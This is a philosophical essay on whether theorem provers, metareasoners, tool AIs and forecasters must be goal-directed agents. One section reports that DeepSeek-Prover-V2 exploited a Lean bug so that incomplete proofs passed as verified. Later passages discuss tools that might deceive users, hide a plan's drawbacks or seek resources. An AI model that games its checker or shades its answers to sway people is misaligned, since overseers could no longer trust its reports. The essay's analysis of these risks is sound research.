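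Most ordering-based provers reason forwards, and most subgoal-reduction provers reason backwards. But if the user of an ordering-based prover starts the waiting list with only the clauses from the negated theorem, every inference has to trace back to the theorem, and the prover behaves much more like a backward reasoner. Some procedures have no theorem to prove and just transform the equations of a theory into rules for simplifying expressions. Bonacina writes that these procedures "do not have a goal", and that making ordering-based provers more sensitive to their goals has long been a challenge for the field. This difficulty suggests that not every prover is already pursuing its theorem.

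Because of examples like these, some people regard logic-based systems as the standard case of AI without goals. Such a system searches for a proof or disproof of a statement, while people choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Some utility function fits such a system, but one fits any behaviour, so the fit isn't evidence that the system has goals.

A better objection is that someone could ask the system which action would maximise some quantity and connect its answers to a machine that carries them out. The combined system would be goal-directed, but as with the farmer's question about fertiliser, the goal would come from whoever asked.

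The objection most relevant to the argument for agency is that Otter still selects which clause to use next, and its rule for selecting may contain a hidden preference for useful inferences. A contradiction is a clause with no alternatives left, so short clauses tend to be closer to one than long clauses. This is why the rule "take the shortest" works. Otter's designers considered where short clauses lead, but the program only measures length. Because length can be a poor guide, users can also make Otter take the oldest waiting clause every so often, so that long clauses don't wait forever. This is also a fixed rule that someone chose for its results.

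Otter is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a reasoner must weigh its inferences by their results, but not to the claim that it must select among them. Whether such a program can be capable enough to matter is a separate question. In principle, a prover with a complete set of inference rules will eventually find a proof of any theorem that follows from its axioms, as long as its search doesn't neglect any possibility forever. Choosing inferences when time is short is a further problem.

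Some of these provers have done impressive work. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, a relative of Otter, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. The successful search took about eight days. EQP had no model of which inferences would be useful, although McCune had experimented with its settings and so made some of those judgments himself. It was also useful only for problems about equations. The best provers since then have been much more general, and they depend heavily on learning and subgoals.

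### Provers that learn

AlphaProof, built by Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It uses a neural network to suggest the next step of a Lean proof and to estimate how promising the resulting position is. A search program explores the suggestions, and Lean checks them. When a step splits a goal in two, the search has to prove both parts. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also generated variations of each one and trained on them before returning to the original.

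In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe a system that learned to produce subgoals itself. They first asked a large general model, DeepSeek-V3, to plan a proof in ordinary language and write an outline of it in Lean. The outline is a series of intermediate statements, each followed by the word `sorry`, which marks a missing proof. A much smaller model then tried to prove each statement, and could use the earlier ones as premises. If it proved them all, the pieces made up a complete proof.

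Ren and colleagues collected several hundred such proofs of problems that the small model couldn't solve in one go, and trained a new model on these proofs and their plans. They then used reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 for the others. Early on, the proofs often departed from the model's own plans, so Ren and colleagues added a penalty for leaving out planned lemmas. This made the proofs follow the plans and improved accuracy on difficult theorems. The early departures suggest that a written list of subgoals doesn't necessarily guide what a model does next.

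One of their examples is a 1992 Olympiad problem, which is to find all whole numbers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The only solutions are 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 15. The model's outline has four subgoals. The first three are easy: p is at least 2, q is at least 3 and r is at least 4. The fourth is the theorem itself, so nearly all of the work remains. The finished proof does contain useful subgoals, such as showing that the ratio of the two expressions is at most 3, which leaves three cases to check. But it also proves simple facts like "p = 2" again and again. A subgoal is supposed to help reach a further goal, and proving the same fact again doesn't. At least some of these subgoals look more like a habit of writing than like planning.

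This system searches by having a trained model write many complete attempts at a proof, which Lean then checks. On miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, the largest model solved about 62 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each and 88.9 per cent with up to 8,192.

Progress since then has been fast. PutnamBench is a harder set of problems from a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The large DeepSeek model solved 47 of 657, according to a check that the benchmark's maintainer, George Tsoukalas, reported in Jiang's 2025 forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin 2026), which replaced it at the top of the open-source rankings, solved 86. By December 2025, Logical Intelligence's company page for its *Aleph prover* listed 637 of 672 problems as solved, with an average of about 17 lemmas per proof in the latest batch. AxiomMath's published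 proofs for the 2025 competition are longer still, and one contains 66 separate theorems.

General-purpose models can now do this work too. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), said in a March 2026 talk, *Lean*, that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. General-purpose models also proved major open results in mathematics that year. The Peterman Post reports that laboratories such as OpenAI generate enormous candidate proofs for unsolved problems and that Lean is critical to verifying them.

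A general model is trained on far more than proofs. It does much of its search in ordinary language, where it can propose an idea, find a mistake and try something else. A formal check may come only at the end. Its subgoals can be sentences such as "first show that the ratio is at most 3". Unlike Otter, it can also represent mathematicians, computers and the program that will check its work, so it could in principle have goals about them.

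### Testing a subgoal on three points

Proving and planning can use the same methods, so the methods alone don't distinguish a proof subgoal from a goal directed at the world. It helps to ask what the goal is about, whether it persists after the proof is finished, and whether the system would pursue it by means other than the formal rules for deriving one statement from another.

For comparison, Kowalski's *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More* describes a passenger on the London Underground who sees smoke. Reasoning forwards, she concludes that there is a fire and therefore an emergency. She has a standing goal of getting help in an emergency, so she then reasons backwards: to get help she must alert the driver, and to alert the driver she must press the alarm button.

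Backward chaining produces both the subgoal "I press the alarm button" and the subgoal "Cain is an ancestor of Irad." But the passenger has to make her statement true, while the prover only has to find out whether its statement follows from the facts and rules it has. If we deleted the fact that Enoch is Irad's father, the prover would fail to find a proof, and it would not act to make the statement true. Kowalski describes an agent's goals as its view of the world as it would like it to be, and its beliefs as its view of the world as it is. By that standard, the prover's subgoal is closer to a question about its beliefs than to a goal.

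A proof subgoal also disappears when the prover has proved it or given up on that line of search. The prover has no reason to keep pursuing a proved subgoal, because a theorem can't stop being proved. Outcomes in the world are less permanent, so a system that pursues them often has to keep checking them. In Kowalski's version of the fox and the crow, the fox fails to pick up the cheese the first time and tries again. After she has eaten it, she still has the goal of finding food whenever she is hungry. However, a goal can last a long time without being world-directed. A program that spent years working through a list of conjectures would have a goal that outlasted any single proof, but the goal would still be about formulas.

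The theorem prover Otter can only apply its inference rules, so it can't persuade a mathematician to add a convenient axiom or look for a fault in the computer it runs on. A language model that writes proofs as text can write anything, including text that the proof checker wrongly accepts.

### A prover that got past its checker

In the first version of the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper, Ren and colleagues reported that, to their surprise, their small model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had not. The small model often used a technique for handling the sizes of finite sets that the large model didn't use, which they called "skill discovery". Within days, members of a Lean forum tried the two examples in the paper and found that neither was a complete proof.

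Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains that the small model had learned to write a combination of commands that triggered a bug in the version of Lean used for training. Lean failed to report that part of the proof was missing, and it never passed the theorem to the kernel. The bug was in Lean's front end, which processes what users write, and newer versions had already fixed it. Ren and colleagues later revised the paper to acknowledge that the small model had exploited the bug. The large model's PutnamBench proofs all passed a stricter check, although one forum member found signs that this model had exploited the same bug on a problem from another set.

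So a prover did use means outside the calculus, but this is weak evidence that it had a goal in the world. Its training rewarded proofs that Lean accepted, which is slightly different from rewarding correct proofs. If the model wrote a false proof that Lean accepted, training made it more likely to write others like it. This could happen without the model representing Lean, the fault or the difference between a real proof and a fake one. A participant in Rute's thread expected the same of any model trained by reinforcement learning, because an exploit found during training earns the same reward as a real success.

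An experiment could help distinguish a habit from a goal. Suppose someone repaired the fault and ran the small model again without further training. If it had learned only a habit, it would keep writing the same commands even though they no longer worked. If it was trying to get its proofs accepted, and could see that Lean was now rejecting them, it should look for another way. Further training would remove the trick in either case, so by Kenton and colleagues' test the training process would count as an agent even if the model didn't.

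This fault is different from errors in the problems themselves. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a forum member pointed out that one miniF2F problem had been translated into Lean incorrectly, and that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had apparently used the mistake to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this proves the statement as written. Every step obeyed the rules, and the prover did what it was asked to do. The proof was useless only because the Lean statement did not match the intended problem.

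Ramana Kumar, by contrast, deliberately exploited a fault he had discovered in Lean's kernel. The fault let a malicious program prove any statement, true or false, and Kumar used it to produce a fake proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture predicts that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The Lean Language Reference's notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the fault's repair in July 2026. According to a comment under *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the fault "cheekily" to help launch his company, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it was cheating.

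Kumar knew the proof was false, understood why Lean would accept it, and wanted a result outside mathematics. The small DeepSeek model needed none of this to get its false proofs accepted. A general model that can read Lean's source code and write programs could search for such a fault on purpose, as Kumar did, but we can't tell from its skill at proving theorems whether it would want to.

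## Choice: how a reasoner with limited time decides what to compute

Otter can use fixed rules for choosing clauses because it has one theorem to prove and can take days to do it. A reasoner with many beliefs and little time seems to need a way to tell which inferences are worth drawing. The first two steps of the argument for agency depend on this need. They are that a capable reasoner must select among inferences, and that selecting well means preferring some computations to others because of what they lead to.

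### Why relevance seems to need a purpose

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that expecting a perfect reasoner to believe everything that follows from its beliefs confuses reasoning with logic. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) describes reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs. "p" and "if p then q" always imply q, but someone who believes the first two shouldn't always come to believe q. It may be better to give up p if q is absurd. Even when q is true, there may be no point in adding it if it is useless, because "the mind is finite" and trivial consequences would leave no room for anything else.

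Harman accepts that we believe many things implicitly, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002. We haven't stored these beliefs, so they don't clutter the mind. A machine can also avoid storing beliefs by working them out only when it needs them, but then it has to decide which ones it needs.

Faster computers don't remove the problem. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered how long a computer would take just to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent by testing every combination of true and false. For 138 independent beliefs there are 2^138 combinations, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A computer that checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than 20 billion years. Cherniak concluded that a rational agent need make only some of the sound inferences that seem useful given its desires.

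Dennett told a story in 1984 about three robots that decide badly what to compute. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it goes off. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing thousands of consequences to ignore until the bomb goes off.

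Relevance seems to depend on a purpose. The colour of the walls is irrelevant because the robot is there for its battery. If it had come to paint the room, the colour would matter and the battery might not.

The philosopher Jane Friedman makes a similar point about gathering knowledge. In an example from *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), someone who wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has spends an hour outside Grand Central Station counting them. She could learn a great deal about the passers-by in that hour, or draw new conclusions from things she already knows, but she would probably lose count. Friedman proposes that if you want to figure out a question, you ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. Steglich-Petersen, in *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons*, likewise calls inquiry "an aim-directed activity". A different philosopher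 with the same surname, Friedman (2024), goes further and argues that the central state of mind in inquiry is an intention to answer a question. If that is right, nothing can inquire without at least one intention.

Together these points make a strong case that a finite reasoner needs a purpose to determine what is relevant. But ruling out exhaustive and random inference doesn't establish that inference must be guided by a purpose unless there are no other options. *Harman's hardness arguments* (Millgram, 1991) criticises Harman for similarly concluding that one way of revising beliefs must be the rational one because its rival is too hard.

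### The value of a computation

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. In 1968, James Matheson and I. J. Good independently introduced the idea of choosing computations by how much they improve a decision. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in the 1980s. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they treat the steps of a search as "decisions in the same sense as actions in the world".

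In its simplest form, their value of computation is

VOC(c) = E[ max U(a | c) ] − max U(a) − cost(c)

- c is a computation, and a is an action the system could take.
- U(a) is the expected utility of the action, given what the system believes now.
- U(a | c) is its expected utility once the system has the result of c.
- max picks the highest value among the available actions.
- E is the average over the results that c might have.

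The system keeps performing the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that looks best.

Suppose a chess program is choosing between two moves. Move A is safe and leads to a position worth 10. Move B is a sacrifice, worth 13 if the attack works and 8 if it doesn't, and the attack works with probability 0.2. The program could find out whether the attack works by searching further, but this would use clock time worth 0.2.

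- Without the search, B is worth 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 8 = 9, so the program plays A and gets 10.
- With the search, it plays B if the attack works and A if it doesn't, and gets 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.6 on average.
- The search improves the decision by 0.6 and costs 0.2, so its value is 0.4.

The program should therefore search, although four times out of five it will still play A. If the attack had less than a one in fifteen chance of working, the search would lose more than it gained on average. And if a successful attack made B worth only 9.5, no result could change the program's move, so the search would waste 0.2. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, calls a position irrelevant when no change in its value could change which move looks best. This definition makes precise the distinction between relevant and irrelevant that Dennett's second robot lacked.

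The simple formula treats each computation as though it were the last, which can make a program stop too early. Suppose the sacrifice works only if two defences both fail, each fails with probability 0.4, and checking one takes time worth 0.1. If the program checks one defence and finds that it fails, B is worth 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 8 = 10, the same as A. The first check can't improve the decision by itself, so the program plays A without checking anything. But if it checked the second defence whenever the first failed, it would find a winning sacrifice 16 per cent of the time. That would gain an average of 0.16 × 3 = 0.48, while the checks would take time worth an average of 0.14.

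The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this by assuming that the system keeps choosing its computations optimally. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that the value is then usually too hard to compute exactly, so programs approximate it. But only a limited amount of thinking can be worthwhile. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove that the number of computations the best policy performs on average is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. In the first chess example, this limit is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

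Even a rough estimate of the value of computation can save a lot of work. Russell wrote a program for the board game Othello that examined whichever position had the highest estimated value of computation. Its opponent was a standard search program that looked six moves ahead and skipped only lines that couldn't affect its choice. Both programs judged positions in the same way. Russell's program won six of the eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program played better, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in the number of positions examined.

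### Where the values come from

The formula can't be used until someone supplies U. In the chess example, the numbers 10, 13 and 8 come from the aim of winning, and the search is worth 0.4 only because of them. If the player needs only a draw to win a tournament, and any position worth at least 8 guarantees one, both moves are good enough and the search is worth −0.2.

The search is worth as much to a parent who wants to lose. Without it, the parent would play B, which averages 9. With it, the parent would play A when the attack works and B when it doesn't, for an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4, which is 0.6 lower and so the same improvement as before. The two improvements can differ when there are more than two moves, but here the same computation is right for opposite goals. Someone who saw only that the program had chosen its search well couldn't tell whether it was trying to win.

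A pure reasoner might try to do without an outside goal by valuing computations for how much they improve its accuracy. If it scores forecasts by adding up their squared distances from the truth, a forecast of 20 per cent for the attack has an expected score of 0.32, which searching reduces to 0. For a digit of pi it hasn't worked out, the best forecast gives each of the ten possibilities 10 per cent and scores 0.9, which working out the digit reduces to 0. If the two computations take the same time, the reasoner should work out the digit of pi first, then the next digit, and so on forever.

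Accuracy alone therefore doesn't make anything relevant. The reasoner also needs a list of questions to answer and a rate at which to trade accuracy for time. Having these is a kind of purpose, but much less than wanting something to happen in the world.

### Selecting without weighing

A reasoner with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, doesn't have to choose what to compute. The need to choose arises only when computing power is limited, so it can't be part of what reasoning is. This matters to what "intelligence" means, but Cherniak's figures suggest that no physical computer will ever have unlimited computing power.

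A finite reasoner can also choose what to compute without weighing results, as Otter does. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a procedure for solving any problem whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a proof. It runs every possible program side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If some 20-bit program can solve the problem, Levin's procedure will too, but it will take roughly a million times as long. That factor doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, so in one theoretical sense no method is much better. But a useful program may be thousands of bits long, which would make the factor far too large for any computer. A reasoner that doesn't weigh its computations therefore needs another way to choose well.

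That source can be the designer, and to some extent it has to be. Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a program that had to evaluate every computation before running it would never start. This is more or less what happens to Dennett's third robot. Every reasoner must therefore select some of its computations by a rule that it follows without first evaluating whether to do so. Russell's Othello program used tables prepared in advance, and it applied its formula without calculating whether that was worth the time. *Thoughts on Goals* accepts that consulting a system's goals at every inference may take too much computation, and suggests giving the system ready-made rules about what to do when.

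In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian argue more broadly that no real system can meet the demands of perfect rationality. They propose bounded optimality instead, which roughly means having the best program that a given machine can run for its tasks. Such a program might do a lot of metareasoning or none, depending on the machine and the tasks. The best program can be one that follows a fixed rule and never compares two computations.

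As with the watch in Yudkowsky's example, the aiming may have happened earlier. The writer Gwern Branwen expects systems that learn to control their own computation to outperform those that don't, but that is a claim about what training will favour.

### Questions that come from someone else

The people in Harman's and Friedman's examples have interests of their own, so it is easy to confuse the purpose behind a question with the reasoning that answers it. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) separates the two. Suppose you believe that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in his umbrella, but another neighbour pesters you about whether he will take it. According to Harman's principle, at least as Jane Friedman states it, you must not form a belief about this, because it would be useless to you.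 Balcerak Jackson and colleagues find this very hard to accept, because the question has come up, the answer is obvious, and there is nothing wrong with drawing the conclusion. They conclude that if there is a rule against clutter, it applies to which questions we ask and not to how we answer them.

A critic could reply that considering a question is already a way of being interested in it. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that such an interest need not have anything to do with a person's desires or aims. Even a pocket calculator calculating 7 × 8 would count as interested in this sense.

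Falbo, in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that the rules of inquiry are practical and not specially concerned with knowledge. A contributor to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* says that David Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* treats inquiry as practical decision-making. If these views are right, the choice of what to investigate is the part of reasoning that most clearly needs a purpose, and a user can make that choice for a machine.

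But the user can't choose everything the reasoner computes. A hard question leads to many smaller ones, and the reasoner has to choose among those by itself. For example, Pei Wang's chapter *The self-organization of goals* explains that his reasoning system, NARS, has three kinds of task. It carries out a judgement by deriving its consequences, a question by finding an answer, and a goal by making a statement true. All three compete for the same limited time and memory. But before NARS pursues a new goal, it weighs that goal against its others, because acting on one could ruin another. It doesn't do this for judgements and questions, which involve only inference.

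Wang also describes how NARS can keep pursuing a derived task after dropping the task that led to it. NARS doesn't keep track of why it adopted each derived task, because that would take too many resources. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and thinks that no truly intelligent system can avoid it. People, for example, now do many things for fun that they began doing as a means to something else. A system that only answers questions would spend time on questions that nobody needs answered any more, but a system that can also act could do real harm by pursuing a leftover goal.

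### Whether preferences about computations extend to the world

A program can rank its computations without ranking anything else. It may even rank them quite differently from the actions they are about. In the chess example, the program estimates that B is probably the worse move, but B is the move it should examine. Hay and colleagues make a related criticism of UCT, a search method used in programs that play Go. UCT treats each simulation like a turn on a slot machine, where a gambler who tries a bad machine loses money. But simulating a terrible move normally takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT simulates moves that seem bad too rarely.

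The cost of computation is more likely to give a program a reason to act on the world. Suppose that renting a second machine for one move costs 0.05 and halves the cost of the search from 0.2 to 0.1. The net gain rises from 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.45, so a program that knew these figures and could rent the machine would do so. This is a small example of the resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom described. An ordinary chess program doesn't rent machines because it can only choose which positions to examine. To do so, it would need options that affect the world and a model of how those options affect its computing.

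A chess program's designers have to add both of these deliberately. A language model that can run programs and search the web may acquire them more easily, because some of the ways it finds things out are already actions in the world.

### Whether inferring is something a thinker does

The argument for agency also counts a reasoner's selections as actions. Philosophers disagree about whether even a person's inferences are actions. Paul Boghossian argued in *What Is Inference?* (2014) that inferring is something we do. On his account, a thinker infers only if he takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He gives the example of a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred anything. By this standard, a theorem prover may not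 infer anything either, since it can use its rules to turn one formula into another without taking the first to support the second.

It is hard to say what "taking" adds. Harman discusses a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts A and B but not their consequence Z. Achilles gets it to accept "if A and B, then Z", then "if all of that, then Z", and so on, but it never accepts Z. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just one more belief, it leads to the same regress. Harman suggests that the tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion. A theorem prover has that readiness if anything does. Boghossian thought that a disposition was not enough, but he found it difficult to say what else is needed.

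Galen Strawson took nearly the opposite view in *Mental Ballistics* (2003). He argued that very little of our thinking is action. We can set our minds to a problem and keep our attention on it, but then we have to wait for a thought to arrive. He compared this to darts, where throwing the dart is an action but the dart's entering the board isn't.

Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, replies that Strawson demands too much control. Someone who wants to divide 1,216 by 8 doesn't directly produce the thought "152", and can't know in advance that she will think it, or she wouldn't need to do the calculation. She doesn't directly control the nerves and muscles that raise her arm either, yet raising an arm is a standard example of an action. Seli proposes counting both as actions we perform by means of a process we have started.

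Strawson also relied on his own experience of thinking, which feels passive to him. Seli suspects that Strawson's theory may have influenced this feeling, and cites an experiment in which people who had read essays against free will showed a weaker sense of control over their actions, as measured indirectly through timing. The experiment involved physical actions, so it provides only suggestive evidence about thought.

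Seli's argument about control is more convincing, but neither view treats every inference as an action. For Strawson, the action is setting oneself to the problem. For Seli, the result counts as an action because the thinker's will started the process that led to it. A mathematician who enters a conjecture into a theorem prover and starts it meets both conditions, and she brings about the proof by using the program. A program that set its own problems would be a better candidate for performing mental actions. Russell's Othello program does this to a small extent, since it chooses which position to examine next and when to stop, but a person chose the game and started the match.

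## Action: when giving an answer changes the world

In the argument for agency, a reasoner's outputs count as actions, as do its selections. Answering a question looks more like acting than choosing a lemma does, because someone may read the answer and act on it. But an output can have no effects, or have effects that played no part in why the system produced it.

Suppose a thermometer in an empty house shows 12°C. When the family comes home, they light the stove because of the reading. The thermometer would still have shown 12°C if the reading had made them open the windows. Now suppose a child who wants a fire presses an ice cube against the thermometer before her parents look. The parents light the stove in both cases, but only the child is an agent in the sense used here, because she picks the reading for what it will make them do.

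An ordinary theorem prover is like the thermometer, because its output doesn't depend on its effects. It would print the same proofs whether they made a mathematician's career or ruined it.

Route planners are a less obvious case. Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that many drivers follow the routes that Google Maps and Waze suggest, which changes the traffic and can make driving in an area much worse. A program that only finds the fastest route from current speeds might send a thousand drivers down the same side street, but it wouldn't have chosen the route to produce that effect. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines a later version that gives different drivers different routes and learns from the traffic that results. That version might send one driver the long way round to keep a road clear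 for the others, although the driver would still see only a line on a map, as with the simpler program.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky also used Google Maps as his main example when, in 2012, he proposed building AI as a tool. His text, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes two programs that both start by calculating, from some fixed data, which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can have the program display the result instead of acting on it. He thought it was a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

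One objection was that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that the tool could take its existing data as given and recommend collecting more, leaving people to decide.

He also distinguished his tool from an oracle, which he thought other writers had treated as an agent locked in a box. Bostrom's categories are a little broader. According to *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, Bostrom allows that an oracle could be a tool without agency, and counts even a pocket calculator as a very narrow superintelligent oracle.

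Yudkowsky's reply focused on showing the result to the user, a step Karnofsky had treated as easy. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of sequences of moves. Nobody can read that, so the program has to choose an explanation. It could do so by modeling the user, predicting what he would believe after each possible explanation, and picking the one that would bring his beliefs closest to the truth. But a program that does this is choosing its output for its effect on a person.

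A small change in what a question-answering program aims for could make it dangerous. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, because it predicts that he will then despair and kill himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky shows that the way a tool displays its answers can hide a goal about its user, but not that every tool must have such a goal. Google Maps draws its routes in a fixed format without predicting what the driver will think of them. A fixed format might explain a complicated plan badly, though, so making a tool's output clear conflicts with keeping the tool free of goals about its reader. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, challenged the institute to prove that any sufficiently advanced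 tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Someone who replied rejected that claim but made a weaker one, that when something goes wrong with an advanced AI, it makes little difference whether its makers meant it to be a tool or an agent.

*Superintelligence 16* suggests a way to avoid some of the deception. A program can search either for a plan that would work well if someone carried it out, or for a message that would work well if someone read it. Suppose a factory owner wants more paperclips. Plan A would make 1,000 boxes, but she finds it so unpleasant that there is only a 1 per cent chance she would agree. Plan B would make 600, with a 90 per cent chance that she would agree.

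- A program that ranks plans by their results if carried out recommends A, because 1,000 is more than 600.
- A program that ranks messages by what would follow from them recommends B, because 0.9 × 600 = 540 is more than 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

The program that ranks messages may seem more helpful because it recommends something the owner will probably do, but its scoring can also reward hiding a plan's drawbacks. If leaving out a drawback of plan B raised her chance of agreeing to 95 per cent, the message would be worth 570. Ranking plans doesn't reward this, because the calculation doesn't include her chance of agreeing.

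### Plans that nobody intended

Bostrom's main worry about tools is that software searching a very large space of plans may find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, even if the software deceives no one. Suppose a hospital asks for a plan to make its waiting list as short as possible. A weak program might suggest longer opening hours, while a stronger one that examined many more plans might suggest refusing all new patients, which would shorten the list much more. Branwen reports that Bostrom expects such "creative" plans to appear once the software is capable enough.

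The program doesn't need to want a short waiting list to produce this plan. If it printed every possible plan with its score, the same one would still rank first. The danger comes from the criterion and from the people who follow the plan without noticing what is wrong with it. So Bostrom's point is a good argument against assuming that tools are safe, but it isn't an argument that they are agents.

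A program may have to plan how to search in order to search well. Branwen, citing Bostrom, warns that the program could discover dangerous subgoals during this planning and carry them out. That would make the program an agent. But the planning could affect the world only if the program could act while searching, such as by renting another machine.

A tool can also recommend plans that rely on the tool itself. *Tools versus agents* points out that most plans will work better if the AI oversees them, so the AI will give higher scores to plans that bring people back for more advice. A shopkeeper who asked how to increase her profits might be told "ask me every morning and do what I suggest". This could be excellent advice, since a plan that takes each day's news into account should work better than a fixed one. The program would recommend a better adviser just as readily if one existed, so the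 advice isn't evidence that it wants to be used.

### Whether Google Maps plans without having goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, was the reviewer who thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky. Kosoy also argued that the ability to produce very sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah replied that the ability to plan doesn't imply goal-directedness, and gave Google Maps as an example. An AI could find plans that get a person what they want when they carry them out, without seeking power or resources itself.

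Kosoy answered that Google Maps is irrelevant because it only works within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world from very little. Kosoy argued that any sufficiently sophisticated model will imply that things like acquiring resources are useful.

Kosoy is right that we can learn little from Google Maps about a planner with a broad model of the world, since a program that represents only roads could hardly plan to seize a power station. But knowing that something is useful for a goal is different from having the goal. A historian may know that Napoleon needed more horses in 1812 without wanting any horses. Similarly, a planner that knows resources are useful wouldn't necessarily try to get them for itself. But its plans would include getting them wherever that helped, so Bostrom's worry about what the plans contain still applies.

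Kosoy also thought it makes little difference whether a human or the AI carries out a plan. A human who can't understand the plan and follows it blindly is in effect an extension of the AI. If the human can understand the plan, they may as well check it and let the AI carry it out.

Blind obedience does remove most of the protection, since a driver who follows directions into a river is no safer than a passenger in a self-driving car that makes the same mistake. The other half of the argument works best for plans that never need to change, but long plans usually do. An AI that carries out its own plan has to notice when something has gone wrong and find another way to the same outcome, which is what having a world-directed goal involves. If a person carries out the plan and comes back with each problem, the AI only has to answer a series of questions, and the person can give up the project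 at any point.

In a later discussion, Shah suggested setting aside the term "goal-directed" and asking instead whether an AI considers various plans, predicts their consequences, rates them and executes the one that scores highest. An AI could be very useful if it only predicted the consequences of plans and explained them in terms people understand. Such an AI is close to Karnofsky's tool, and it leaves open Yudkowsky's question of how the AI chooses its words.

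### A forecast that causes a bank run

People act on forecasts, so a predictor can change what happens even though it recommends nothing and seems to be the safest kind of question-answerer. Suppose a company publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, in which frightened customers all withdraw their money at once. If the forecast is below one half, customers stay calm and a run happens with probability 0.10. If it is one half or more, they panic and a run happens with probability 0.98.

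Two forecasts are accurate. If the company publishes 0.10, the probability of a run is 0.10, and if it publishes 0.98, the probability is 0.98. They don't get the same score, though. Counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, the expected squared error of a forecast q is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of a run. An accurate forecast makes the first part zero, but the second part remains, and it is smaller when the outcome is closer to certain. It is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, or about 0.02, for the high one.

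We can compare this with the errors the same forecasts would make on records from years when nobody published forecasts and one bank in ten had a run.

| Forecast | Chance of a run if published | Expected error if published | Expected error on past records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

If the company fits its forecaster only to past records, the best forecast is 0.10. No forecast can change whether the banks in those records had a run, so a forecast of 0.98 is a bad description of what happened.

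Suppose instead that the company tries many forecasters in different towns and keeps those with the lowest error after publication. Across 100 banks, a forecaster that always gives 0.10 has a total error of about 9, and about ten banks have runs. One that always gives 0.98 has a total error of about 2, and about 98 banks have runs. The company keeps the second forecaster. Neither the forecaster nor anyone at the company needs to know that the forecasts cause runs. The company's selection process would count as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. If high forecasts stopped causing panic, the process would select a different forecaster, although the one chosen earlier would still give 0.98.

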